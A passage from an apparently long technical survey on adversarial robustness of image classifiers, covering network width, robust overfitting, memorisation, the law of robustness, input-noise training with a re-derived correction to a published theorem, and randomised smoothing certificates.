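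|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, weight 1 | 15.4 points | 9.6 points | 48.0% | 50.1% |
| Plain, best weight | 18.7 points | 9.8 points | 49.2% | 55.8% |
| TRADES, $\beta=6$ | 16.4 points | 10.3 points | 47.8% | 54.2% |
| TRADES, best $\beta$ | 18.9 points | 13.0 points | 48.0% | 56.4% |

The weight in plain adversarial training multiplies the increase in loss caused by the attack, so a weight of 1 gives the usual robust loss. In every row, making the network ten times wider reduces the drop by about six to nine points. The 2017 networks differed by 5.4 points, so two groups using different training methods found effects of similar size.

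These results also allow a rough check of the small-budget formula. In that theory, the weight multiplies the push on the parameters, so doubling it should double the parameter shift and quadruple the rise in clean loss. When Wu and colleagues doubled the weight from 1 to 2, the estimated drop in clean accuracy went from 15.4 to 23.0 points at width 1 and from 9.6 to 9.8 at width 10. Accuracy and loss are different measures, but neither drop came close to quadrupling. A budget of 8/255 is evidently too large for the formula to hold in these networks, even though people can hardly see a perturbation of that size.

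The wide network's clean accuracy may have barely changed because the network had enough capacity to fit both the clean training images and their attacked versions. When a network can make both terms of the training objective small, changing their relative weight need not lower clean accuracy much. The change in weight still raised robust accuracy on attacked images from 50.1% to 55.8%.

### Robust overfitting

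The measured increase in clean loss also depends on when training stops. In ordinary training, a network's accuracy on new images usually keeps improving slightly even after it has fitted the training set. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that adversarial training instead leads to what they called robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy peaked soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then fell for the rest of training, while robust loss on the training images kept falling.

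The table compares each network at its peak robust accuracy with the same network at the end of training. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet is a large collection of varied photographs. The ℓ∞ budget was 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on the other datasets.

| Dataset | Robust accuracy, peak | Robust accuracy, end | Clean accuracy, peak | Clean accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
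| SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

On the three datasets of small images, clean accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell. Selecting a CIFAR-10 network by clean accuracy alone would favour the final one, whose clean accuracy is half a percentage point higher but whose robust accuracy is 8.2 points lower. On ImageNet, both accuracies fell, but clean accuracy fluctuated by about 14 points over the last few epochs, so its final value means little.

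Stopping early also changes how training methods compare. Rice and colleagues measured plain PGD training and TRADES each at its own peak. PGD had 56.8% robust accuracy and 86.1% clean accuracy, while TRADES had 55.0% and 84.1%. Much of TRADES's apparent advantage over plain training came from comparing a TRADES network near its peak with a PGD network that had trained for too long.

Extra width and longer training both help a network fit its training set, but they had opposite effects on robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues found that longer training lowered robust accuracy at every width they tried. Extra width raised both its peak during training and its final value, except at intermediate widths, where the final value fell before rising again. This is the double descent seen earlier in linear regression. So overfitting from long training isn't a reason to prefer small networks. Weight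 penalties and two ways of altering the training images all reduced the overfitting, but none worked better on its own than stopping early. Holding out 1,000 training images was enough to choose the stopping point.

### Memorised robustness

Li and Li offer an explanation for networks that classify clean test images well and resist attacks on their training images, but fail on attacked test images. Suppose that a network $f_{\text{clean}}$ of moderate size classifies clean images accurately but isn't robust. One can build another classifier from it:

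$$f(x)=\begin{cases}y_i & \text{if } \|x-x_i\|\le r \text{ for some training image } x_i,\\ f_{\text{clean}}(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Every attacked version of a training image lies within $r$ of the original, so this classifier labels all of them correctly. The rule never assigns two labels to the same image if training images of different classes are more than $2r$ apart. Li and Li assume this separation, and earlier work found it in real image datasets. A new image almost never lies within $r$ of a training image, so on new images the classifier is as accurate, and as vulnerable to attack, as $f_{\text{clean}}$.

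A ReLU network can compute the distance to one training image with a number of parameters roughly proportional to the number of pixel values $D$. Memorising $N$ images this way therefore takes about $ND$ extra parameters, up to logarithmic factors. For CIFAR-10, $ND$ is about 154 million, but real networks can fit nearly all the attacked training images with fewer parameters. The 34-layer network at width factor 10 has about 46 million parameters, and after adversarial training it classified 99.6% of attacked training images correctly. At width factors of 1, 2 and 5, it classified 64.2%, 79.8% and 97.4% correctly.

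True robustness can require far more parameters. Li and Li prove that for some data distributions with well-separated classes and a small accurate classifier, any network that is substantially robust on new inputs needs a number of parameters that grows exponentially with $D$. This is a worst case, and there is no evidence that photographs are like it. By contrast, Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, proved that if the data is clean and well separated and the attack is not too strong, some large networks fit attacked training data almost perfectly and still resist attacks on new data. The capacity they need depends on how smooth the target function is.

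Memorisation might explain why wider networks lose less clean accuracy. By memorising, the classifier built above achieves a nearly perfect robust training error without losing clean accuracy, but it gains no robustness on new images. A wide network might likewise satisfy part of the training objective by memorising. The comparison from 2017 fits this account, since the wide network's training loss was fifty times lower and its robust test accuracy only 2.1 points higher. But memorisation can't be the full explanation, because with the best value of $\beta$ at each width, Wu and colleagues' widest network beat the narrowest by 8.4 points in both robust accuracy on *test* images and clean accuracy.

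Li and Li also studied how training might lead to memorisation. They analysed a two-layer network on artificial inputs made of several patches, one containing a signal related to the label and the others containing random noise. The network first learns some of the signal. The attack weakens that signal in the training examples, so this learning stalls and the network starts to memorise the noise in each example. By the end of training, it classifies clean inputs and attacked training inputs correctly but misclassifies at least about half of attacked new inputs.

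In a simulation with 20 training examples, clean test accuracy was 98.5% and robust test accuracy was 17.5%. The attack radius equalled the strength of the signal, so an attacker could erase the signal and even an ideal classifier would have to guess. The simulation illustrates memorisation but exaggerates the harm it causes.

### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Bubeck and Sellke proved a lower bound on the size of networks that fit their training data smoothly. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input. For $n$ training examples with $d$ inputs and noisy targets, they showed that with high probability every function in a class with $p$ parameters that fits the data better than the noise level should allow has

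$$\text{Lipschitz constant}\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $\epsilon$ is how far the mean squared training error lies below it. The bound leaves out logarithmic factors and assumes that the parameters aren't enormous. About $n$ parameters are enough to fit $n$ targets, but fitting them with a gentle slope takes about $nd$.

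The argument first bounds the probability that one fixed function with Lipschitz constant $K$ matches $n$ random labels of +1 and −1. When the input dimension $d is high, a function with a gentle slope takes nearly the same value almost everywhere. (This property of the input distribution is called isoperimetry, and Gaussian inputs have it.) The function therefore can't be near +1 on a substantial share of inputs and near −1 on another, and one of the two regions has a probability of at most about $e^{-d/K^2}$. Many training examples carry each label, so the chance of matching them all is at most about $e^{-nd/K^2}$. A class with $p$ parameters behaves like a collection of roughly $e^p$ functions. For any of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the labels, $p$ must be at least about $nd/K^2$, which means $K$ must be at least about $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

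Bubeck and Sellke compare the bound with the MNIST networks in a passage they call highly speculative. Images of digits vary in far fewer ways than their 784 pixels would allow, so they replace $d$ with an effective dimension between 15 and 150. With 60,000 images, this puts $nd$ between about one and ten million. The networks became robust at between 200,000 and three million parameters, which is closer to this range than to the number of training images.

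"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" estimates that robust networks for ImageNet would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the networks of 2021 had between 100 million and one billion. The estimate is based on the full collection of 14 million images. Most ImageNet networks train on a subset of about 1.3 million, and using that figure would lower the estimate to between one and ten billion parameters.

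The bound's form is more useful than its numerical values. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) restates it with explicit constants. With 60,000 examples and 95% confidence, this version applies only if the training error is at least 0.63 below the noise variance. Training error can't be negative, so the noise variance must be at least 0.63. Bubeck and Sellke tentatively put the noise in MNIST at a couple of per cent, which is too low for the explicit version to apply.

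A smooth fit to the training data may still predict poorly. To show that $nd$ parameters are enough, Bubeck and Sellke construct a function with a smooth bump at each training example and zero everywhere else. This function fits every training example with a gentle slope but does not generalise to new ones. Li and Li also need about $nd$ parameters for memorising. The bound therefore concerns how large a network must be to resist attacks on its training set. It does not determine clean accuracy or robustness on new images, and it does not apply to a network that stops training before it fits the noise. Bubeck and Sellke connect this exception to Rice and colleagues' success with early stopping.

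### Equal data, unequal compute

The comparisons of width on CIFAR-10 use the same training images for every network, and Wu and colleagues also kept the number of epochs the same. But a wider network takes longer per epoch. One training run took 12 hours at width 1 and 32 hours at width 10, so part of width's apparent benefit could come from extra computation. Training the narrow network for another 20 hours might help somewhat, since it is far from fitting its attacked training images. It probably wouldn't close an eight-point gap in clean accuracy, because Rice and colleagues found that clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by only half a point between the point of highest robust accuracy and the end of training.

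Extra data may improve robust accuracy more than extra width does. Wu and colleagues tested some of their networks with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that is harder to resist than PGD alone. A 34-layer network at width 10 reached 54.7% accuracy under attack. A 28-layer network of the same width, trained with extra unlabelled images, reached 60.0%, and doubling its width raised this to 61.8%. Extra data can also reduce the drop in clean accuracy caused by adversarial training, as it did in robust self-training, but Bunzel's matched comparisons showed that the drop persists in recent networks.

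Deng and colleagues set out to explain why the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training rises and then falls as models grow. The CIFAR-10 networks show only the fall. On MNIST there must also be a rise, at sizes too small for adversarial training to work. A model with no capacity predicts one digit for every image under either kind of training, so the gap is zero. As the network grows, ordinary training soon makes it accurate while adversarial training still collapses, and the gap climbs to around 80 points or more. Once the network is large enough to resist the attack, the gap falls to less than one point.

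This matches the shape that Deng and colleagues describe, but on MNIST the extra loss on clean data rises because small networks can learn to recognise clean digits but need much more capacity to recognise attacked ones. In quadratic regression, the rise came from a small effect of curvature.

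## Input noise in linear regression: when it lowers the cost

Deng and colleagues also expected that adding random noise to the inputs during training would lower sensitivity, because a small perturbation hardly changes the distribution of very noisy inputs, and so hardly changes the distribution of the loss. Smoothed classifiers, which the next section covers, rely on the same idea. For linear regression, they proved that large noise does lower sensitivity when the loss is measured on noisy inputs. On clean inputs, with plenty of data, the noise itself raises the loss, and adversarial training then usually raises it by more than it would have without noise.

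### Noise training is ridge regression

Let $\vartheta$ be a noise vector whose entries are independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma_r^2$. A linear model's prediction from the noisy input is $\theta^\top x+\theta^\top\vartheta$. The second part is pure error with variance $\sigma_r^2\|\theta\|^2$, so the average loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\theta^\top(x+\vartheta))^2\big] = L(\theta)+\sigma_r^2\|\theta\|^2 .$$

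Noise training therefore minimises the ridge regression objective, with the noise variance as the penalty. If the features are uncorrelated with variance $\sigma_x^2$, it multiplies every coefficient by the same factor:

$$\theta_{\text{noise}}=\frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_r^2}\,\theta_0=\frac{\theta_0}{1+t},\qquad t=\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_x^2}.$$

Suppose someone predicts weight from heights measured with an unreliable tape. An unusually tall reading is partly due to measurement error, so the best prediction of weight rises less per centimetre than it would with an accurate tape.

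The noise need not be small or Gaussian for this result to hold. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) notes that the match with ridge regression is exact for linear regression but only approximate for logistic regression. In logistic regression, the penalty on each example is also multiplied by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability. This factor is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when the prediction is made with 99% confidence, so most of the penalty on large coefficients comes from examples with uncertain predictions.

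The general link between noise and penalties comes from Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*. A Tikhonov regulariser penalises the derivatives of the fitted function. Bishop expanded the squared error of a neural network $f$ for small input noise and found two extra terms, one with the squared slope of $f$ and one with the error times the curvature of $f$. Bishop argued that the second term drops out at the minimum if the network is flexible enough, because the error then averages to nearly zero at every input. That leaves the penalty

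$$\sigma_r^2\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_x f(x)\|^2,$$

which for a linear model is $\sigma_r^2\|\theta\|^2$ again. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) reaches the same penalty by assuming that the network fits its training targets almost exactly, and concludes that noise training favours functions that are flat around each training point.

Bishop's argument isn't quite right for curved functions. The second term is close to zero at the minimum, but its slope there may not be, so it can still move the minimum. Take $y=x^2$ with standard normal $x$ and a noise variance of 0.01. Among all functions of the input, noise training selects approximately $0.98x^2+0.01$, while Bishop's penalty selects $0.98x^2+0.02$. *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (Morisset, Durmus and Hardy, 2026) gives a decomposition that accounts for the difference.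 For a model linear in fixed features, it splits the loss on randomly altered data into the error of the fit to the average altered features and a quadratic penalty set by the features' covariance. (A third term appears if the alterations also change the targets.) Noise raises the average of $x^2$ by 0.01, which the slope penalty alone doesn't reflect. It leaves the average of $x$ unchanged, so for linear regression on the raw inputs only the ridge penalty remains.

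### Random noise against an attack

Bishop also derived how far small noise moves the weights. With the squared error as written here, the shift is

$$\Delta\approx-\sigma_r^2\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_x f\|^2 .$$

This shift closely resembles the adversarial influence function, which also multiplies the inverse Hessian by the direction in which the model becomes more sensitive to its inputs. But the shift from noise is proportional to the square of the noise's standard deviation, while the shift from an attack is proportional to the attack's radius. This is because random noise lowers an error about as often as it raises it, so the first-order effects cancel, whereas an attacker always raises the error. The increase in clean loss is quadratic in the shift, so for small noise it grows with the fourth power of the standard deviation.

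The two penalties also differ in that an attack's first-order penalty is proportional to the average absolute residual, while the noise penalty doesn't depend on the residuals. So when the target is an exact linear function of the features, training with noise shrinks the coefficients at any noise level, but training against a weak attack doesn't change them.

For uncorrelated features of equal variance, ℓ2 adversarial training and noise training both shrink all coefficients by a common factor, so they produce models from the same set. In the worked example of linear regression, with feature variance 1, a true coefficient of 1 and target noise of variance 0.25, adversarial training at radius 0.1 had the same effect as a ridge penalty of 0.045. Input noise with a standard deviation of 0.21 therefore produces the same model.

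With more features, noise of this size is much longer than the attack. If the coefficient vector still has length 1 but is spread over 100 features, the equivalent noise has the same standard deviation in each feature and a total length of about 2.1, 21 times the attack's radius. Most of this noise doesn't affect the prediction, because a random direction in 100 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the coefficient vector.

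*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states that, in linear regression with Gaussian features, the gap between a model's robust and ordinary performance shrinks to zero as the number of features grows, provided the model only has to withstand all but a fixed share of random perturbations. The gap does not shrink to zero if the perturbations are adversarial.

### The theorem on noise and sensitivity

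Deng and colleagues combine noise training with adversarial training. The attacker perturbs the noisy input $x+\vartheta$, and adversarial training minimises the resulting worst-case loss. The exact robust loss, for which *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* gives a finite-sample version, has the same form whatever the inputs are. We can therefore reuse the earlier formula for the cost without noise, $r^2(\mathbb{E}|\eta|)^2/\sigma_x^2$, after replacing the feature variance with $\sigma_x^2+\sigma_r^2$ and the residual with

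$$\tilde\eta=y-\theta_{\text{noise}}^\top(x+\vartheta).$$

Input noise has two opposing effects on the rise in clean loss. It increases the curvature of the loss, so a given attack moves the coefficients less. It also makes the inputs less informative, which enlarges the residuals, and the attack's push on the coefficients is proportional to the average absolute residual.

Theorem 5.4 of their paper gives the ratio of sensitivity with noise to sensitivity without it. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the target, the printed ratio, rewritten in terms of $t$, is

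$$\frac{S_{\text{noise}}}{S}=\frac{1}{1+t}\left(1+\frac{2t}{1+t}\cdot\frac{\sigma_x^2\|\theta_0\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

apart from sampling error. They conclude that when $\sigma_r$ is large, sensitivity is lower with noise than without it, and that it keeps falling as the noise grows. Their closing summary drops the condition on size and says that noise during training "would help reduce the model sensitivity".

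### A doubled term in the proof

The factor 2 in this formula should be 1. To see why, write the residual as

$$\tilde\eta=(\theta_0-\theta_{\text{noise}})^\top x-\theta_{\text{noise}}^\top\vartheta+w,$$

where $w$ is the noise in the target. The first part is the signal lost by shrinking the coefficients, and the second is the input noise that still gets through. Their variances are

$$\frac{t^2}{(1+t)^2}\,\sigma_x^2\|\theta_0\|^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{t}{(1+t)^2}\,\sigma_x^2\|\theta_0\|^2,$$

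which add up to $\frac{t}{1+t}\,\sigma_x^2\|\theta_0\|^2$. Deng and colleagues' proof assigns this total to *each* of the two parts and so counts it twice.

The error is easy to see when the noise is very large. The coefficients then shrink to zero, so the model predicts zero for every input and the residual is the target itself, with variance $\sigma_x^2\|\theta_0\|^2+\sigma^2$. The printed formula implies a larger variance, $2\sigma_x^2\|\theta_0\|^2+\sigma^2$.

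Let $k=\sigma_x^2\|\theta_0\|^2/\sigma^2$ be the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance that the features explain divided by the variance that they don't. For Gaussian data the corrected ratio is

$$\frac{S_{\text{noise}}}{S}=\frac{1}{1+t}\left(1+\frac{k\,t}{1+t}\right).$$

Neither this correction nor the figures that follow appear in Deng and colleagues' paper. They come from redoing the calculation.

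The ratio is below 1 only when $t$ exceeds $k-1$. If the features explain at most half of the target's variance, so that $k$ is at most 1, any amount of noise lowers sensitivity. For larger $k$, adding noise at first *raises* sensitivity. The ratio climbs to

$$\frac{(k+1)^2}{4k}\quad\text{at}\quad t=\frac{k-1}{k+1}$$

and then falls. With $k=4$, where the features explain 80% of the variance, the peak is 1.56 at $t=0.6$, and sensitivity drops below its original value only when the noise has more than three times the variance of the features. The printed formula would put the peak at 2.53 and the crossing point at $t=7$, so the correction makes noise look better than Deng and colleagues' own formula does. Their conclusion about large noise holds with either version. But with $k=9$ the noise must have more than eight times the features' variance, and the better the features predict the target,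 the more noise it takes.

The formula also assumes that everything is Gaussian, although the theorem doesn't state this. Sensitivity depends on the average absolute residual, but the proof substitutes the variance. For Gaussian residuals, the square of the average absolute residual is $2/\pi$ times the variance, and this factor cancels in a ratio. If the target noise is always +1 or −1, the two quantities are equal when there is no input noise. Adding Gaussian input noise changes the shape of the residual distribution as well as its spread, so the factor no longer cancels and the ratio of variances is wrong.

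The result also depends on how the attack radius is set. Deng and colleagues base it on the average length of the clean inputs, so the attack is equally strong with and without noise. Their relative budget could just as naturally refer to the noisy inputs, since those are what the attacker perturbs. For Gaussian features, noise multiplies the squared length of the inputs by $1+t$ on average. Using the noisy inputs therefore cancels the first factor and leaves a ratio of $1+kt/(1+t)$, which is above 1 at every noise level, so noise never lowers sensitivity under this convention.

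### Noisy inputs and clean inputs

The theorem compares two losses on noisy inputs, one after noise training alone and one after noise training combined with adversarial training. This comparison is relevant if the model will receive inputs with the same noise in use, as it might from a poor sensor. It doesn't apply to a model that will receive clean inputs.

Randomised smoothing instead adds noise on purpose at prediction time and averages the predictions over many noisy copies of the input. For a linear model the noise averages out, because the mean of $\theta^\top(x+\vartheta)$ over the noise is $\theta^\top x$, the prediction from the clean input. So clean loss is also the right measure for an averaged linear prediction.

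On clean inputs, noise training has already moved the coefficients away from the clean optimum. This alone adds

$$\sigma_x^2\|\theta_0\|^2\left(\frac{t}{1+t}\right)^2$$

to the clean loss. It also changes how adversarial training affects that loss. Unlike at the clean optimum, the clean loss has a slope at the noise-trained coefficients, and adversarial training shrinks them further in the direction in which that loss rises. A first-order term therefore appears:

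$$2r\,\|\theta_0\|\,\frac{t}{(1+t)^2}\,\mathbb{E}|\tilde\eta| .$$

Take the worked example again, with feature variance 1, a true coefficient of 1 and target noise of variance 0.25, so that $k=4$. Let the attack radius be 0.1 and the input noise have variance 0.25, which means $t=0.25$. Noise training lowers the coefficient from 1 to 0.8 and adds 0.04 to the clean loss. The average absolute residual on noisy inputs is 0.535, so adversarial training lowers the coefficient by about another 0.1 × 0.535 / 1.25 = 0.043. This adds about 0.019 to the clean loss, of which 0.017 comes from the first-order term. Without input noise, the same formula gave an increase of only 0.0016. (Minimising the robust loss exactly gives 0.020 with noise and 0.0019 without.)

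On noisy inputs, adversarial training adds only 0.0023 to the loss, so sensitivity by the theorem's measure is 1.44 times its value without noise. On clean inputs, the increase in loss is twelve times as large as without noise. Even on clean data, Deng and colleagues' second-order formula would not reveal this, because it leaves out the slope and would give 0.0018.

The table repeats the calculation for other noise levels, using the first-order shift throughout.

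| Noise variance, relative to features | Coefficient after noise training | Sensitivity ratio on noisy inputs | Clean loss added by noise training | Clean loss added by adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.0016 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.44 | 0.04 | 0.019 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 1.56 | 0.14 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.25 | 0.036 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.030 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.015 |

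At $t=3$, the point beyond which noise lowers sensitivity by the theorem's measure, noise training alone has added 0.56 to a clean loss of 0.25. At $t=9$, sensitivity has more than halved, but the coefficient is only a tenth of its true value, and predicting zero for every input would be little worse. The increase in clean loss from adversarial training falls back to 0.0016 only when the noise has about 110 times the variance of the features. The coefficient is then about 0.009, so the model's predictions barely depend on its input.

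The contrast grows as the attack radius shrinks, because the first-order term is proportional to the radius and the ordinary increase in clean loss is proportional to its square. At a radius of 0.01 and $t=0.25$, adversarial training adds 0.0017 to the clean loss with noise and 0.000016 without it.

The noise does not improve robustness here either. Under an attack of radius 0.1 on clean inputs, the ordinary model has a robust loss of 0.340 and the adversarially trained model 0.338. Adding noise with $t=0.25$ during adversarial training raises the robust loss to 0.383. Adversarial training without noise already produces the amount of shrinkage that works best against the attack, so further shrinkage raises both the clean and the robust loss.

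Experiments on image classifiers show a similar split between clean and noisy inputs. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) reports the test loss of networks trained on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 added to a varying share of the training images. Adding noise to as little as 5% of the training images substantially cut the loss on noisy test images. On clean test images, the mildest noise gave the lowest loss, while the strongest began to raise it, especially when a large share of the training images was noisy. The experiments used random noise, so they don't show what effect adversarial training would have had.

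### Limited data

These calculations assume unlimited training data. With few examples, noise training can lower the clean loss by shrinking the coefficients, just as adversarial training can. In the regression that Javanmard and colleagues analysed, with $V=\sigma=1$ and two examples per parameter, ordinary least squares has a clean loss of 2.00. Training on many noisy copies of each example, with a noise variance of 0.5, lowers it to 1.41. With ten examples per parameter, the best noise variance is 0.1, which lowers the loss only from 1.11 to 1.10.

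This noise level corresponds to the best ridge penalty in that setting. Once noise training has shrunk the coefficients by the right amount, adversarial training can only raise the clean loss. The measured increase may therefore look worse after noise training than after ordinary training, even when the final model is better, so the comparison should include the final model's clean loss.

Morisset and colleagues derived the test error of regression on fixed or random features when the training data are altered by noise or in many other ways, and the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples. Their simulations used Gaussian data and included models whose features could not represent the true function. In those cases, altering the training data often greatly reduced the variance over a wide range of ridge penalties, and the bias did not always rise as the alterations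 became stronger. In a correctly specified linear model with unlimited data, by contrast, there is no variance for shrinkage to reduce, so any input noise raises the clean loss.

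## Randomised smoothing of classifiers: noise level and clean accuracy

Averaging a linear regression's predictions over noisy copies of the input doesn't change them, so noise raises the clean loss only through training. A neural network classifier is not linear, and both training on noisy inputs and voting over noisy copies can lower its clean accuracy. In return, randomised smoothing can give a prediction a certified radius, which adversarial training alone can't.

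### The vote and the certificate

The standard method comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. It starts from any classifier $f$, the base classifier, and builds a smoothed classifier $g$ that returns the label $f$ gives most often to noisy copies of the input:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\vartheta)=c\big),\qquad \vartheta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

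Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the winning label has probability $p_A$, then $g$ returns the same label everywhere within an ℓ2 distance of

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations: 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.99 becomes 2.33. Suppose $\sigma=0.5$ and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies of a photograph "cat". The certified radius is then 0.64, a little more than the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 that RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10. If the classifier labels 99% of them "cat", the radius is 1.16.

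To see where the formula comes from, imagine the base classifier that would be worst for the defender, given that it labels a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies "cat". Cohen and colleagues show that this classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's perturbation, at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from the input. Moving the input a distance $s$ towards the boundary lowers the share of "cat" votes to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-s/\sigma)$, which reaches one half when $s=R$. Any other classifier with the same $p_A$ keeps its majority at least that far. The result assumes nothing about $f$, so it applies to networks of any size. (The formula treats all the remaining votes as going to one rival label. When they are spread over several, a version that also uses the runner-up's share gives a larger radius.)

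Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning label, then 100,000 more to find a lower bound on its probability that holds with 99.9% confidence. If the bound is not above one half, the method abstains. Even if the base classifier assigns that label to all 100,000 copies, the bound is 0.99993, which gives a radius of about $3.8\sigma$. Certifying a larger radius with this many copies therefore requires more noise, however good the base classifier is.

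### Accuracy at each noise level

The table gives the 2019 results on ImageNet for a 50-layer residual network. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large.

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 2.0 | Certified at 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
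| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |

(A summary table in the paper pairs the 19% at radius 2.0 with $\sigma=0.5$, which can't be right, because the largest possible radius at that noise level is 1.9.)

Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) measured the accuracy of the 2019 networks class by class in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*. Without noise, accuracy on the median ImageNet class was 78%, so smoothing lowered accuracy by very roughly 10 points at $\sigma=0.25$, 20 at 0.5 and more than 30 at 1.0. On CIFAR-10, the median class had 91% accuracy without noise, and the smoothed classifiers' overall clean accuracy was 77%, 66% and 47% at the same three noise levels.

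A given amount of noise lowers accuracy more on CIFAR-10 than on datasets with larger images. Averaging each two-by-two block of pixels in a large image halves the standard deviation of the noise while keeping most of the visual detail. Cohen and colleagues use this to show that doubling an image's height and width allows twice the noise, and so twice the certified radius, with the same predictions.

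Abstentions also lower accuracy slightly when the vote uses few noisy copies of each image. On ImageNet at $\sigma=0.25$, the smoothed classifier abstained on 12% of images and was right on 65% with 100 copies. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1% and was right on 69%. Most of the abstentions were on images that it would have got wrong anyway.

### Networks that have never seen noise

Smoothing an ordinarily trained network removes most of its accuracy. Mohapatra and colleagues found that smoothing at $\sigma=0.25$ lowered accuracy on the median ImageNet class from 78% to 10%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to zero for more than three quarters of the classes.

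Cohen and colleagues explain this by the geometry of high dimensions. Gaussian noise at $\sigma=0.25$ moves a CIFAR-10 image a distance of about 14, so noisy images lie far from anything in an ordinary training set, and the network has never learned to classify them. They therefore train the base classifier on noisy images, with the same noise level as in the vote. All the accuracies in the table above come from networks trained this way. Noise training prevents the collapse, but accuracy remains lower than that of a network that classifies clean images.

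### Labellings that noise makes impossible to fit

One possible reason is that noise training restricts what a classifier can learn. Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, model this training as a vote among the training examples. Each example votes for its own label at a point $x$, weighted by the noise density at its distance from $x$. The paper proves that the vote can reproduce any labelling of the training set until the noise level passes a threshold, after which some labellings become impossible.

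The proof gives one example a different label from all the others. The smoothed classifier assigns that example the others' label once their combined weight at that point exceeds the example's own. If three points lie on a line at −1, 0 and 1, and the middle one has the different label, each neighbour has $e^{-1/2\sigma^2}$ times the middle point's weight there. The neighbours' combined weight is larger than the middle point's when $\sigma$ exceeds 0.85.

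To test the idea on a network, Gao and colleagues gave every MNIST image a random label and trained a small convolutional network on them, repeating the experiment 30 times. Without noise, the network memorised all the training labels. Its training accuracy fell steadily as the noise grew, and voting lowered it further. Test accuracy stayed at about 10%, as it must with random labels. So noise makes arbitrary labels harder to memorise, but this experiment can't show whether that hurts accuracy on real labels, where memorising is often undesirable.

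In their other experiments, on MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of German traffic signs, training and test accuracy both fell as the noise grew and the gap between them narrowed, so the networks were underfitting.

I doubt that the theorem's threshold is the reason, at least on CIFAR-10.

A point's $N$ neighbours, all at distance $D$, together outweigh it only when $\sigma$ exceeds $D/\sqrt{2\ln N}$. CIFAR-10's pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.2, which puts two unrelated images roughly 16 apart. With 50,000 training images, the threshold is about 3.4, more than three times the largest noise level in the table. A more likely explanation is that the networks lacked the capacity or the training time to fit so many noisy versions of each image.

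### Regions that shrink

The vote itself can also turn correct predictions into wrong ones. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that a bounded decision region, where a decision region is the set of inputs the classifier assigns to a class, shrinks and eventually vanishes as the noise grows.

Suppose a classifier on a line assigns the interval from −1 to 1 to class A and everything else to class B. At $\sigma=1$, smoothing shrinks class A's interval slightly, to between −0.93 and 0.93. Above $\sigma=1.48$, more than half of the noisy copies of even the midpoint land outside the original interval, so the smoothed classifier assigns every point to class B.

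The effect is far stronger in high dimensions. At $\sigma=0.25$, nearly all noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image lie at a distance of about 14 from it, so smoothing wipes out any ball-shaped region with a radius well below 14. A half-space, which has a single flat boundary, loses nothing, because most noisy copies of a point stay on the same side as the point. Cohen and colleagues used this to prove that smoothing never changes the predictions of a two-class linear classifier. Real decision regions are somewhere between a ball and a half-space, and classes with more enclosed regions should lose more.

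Accuracies on individual CIFAR-10 classes fit this account. The table gives overall clean accuracy from Cohen and colleagues, and averages for the worst and best class from Mohapatra and colleagues. All the networks were trained with noise. The last two columns, also from Mohapatra and colleagues, give the average certified radius.

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Clean accuracy | Worst class | Best class | Radius, correct images | Radius, all images |
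|---|---|---|---|---|---|
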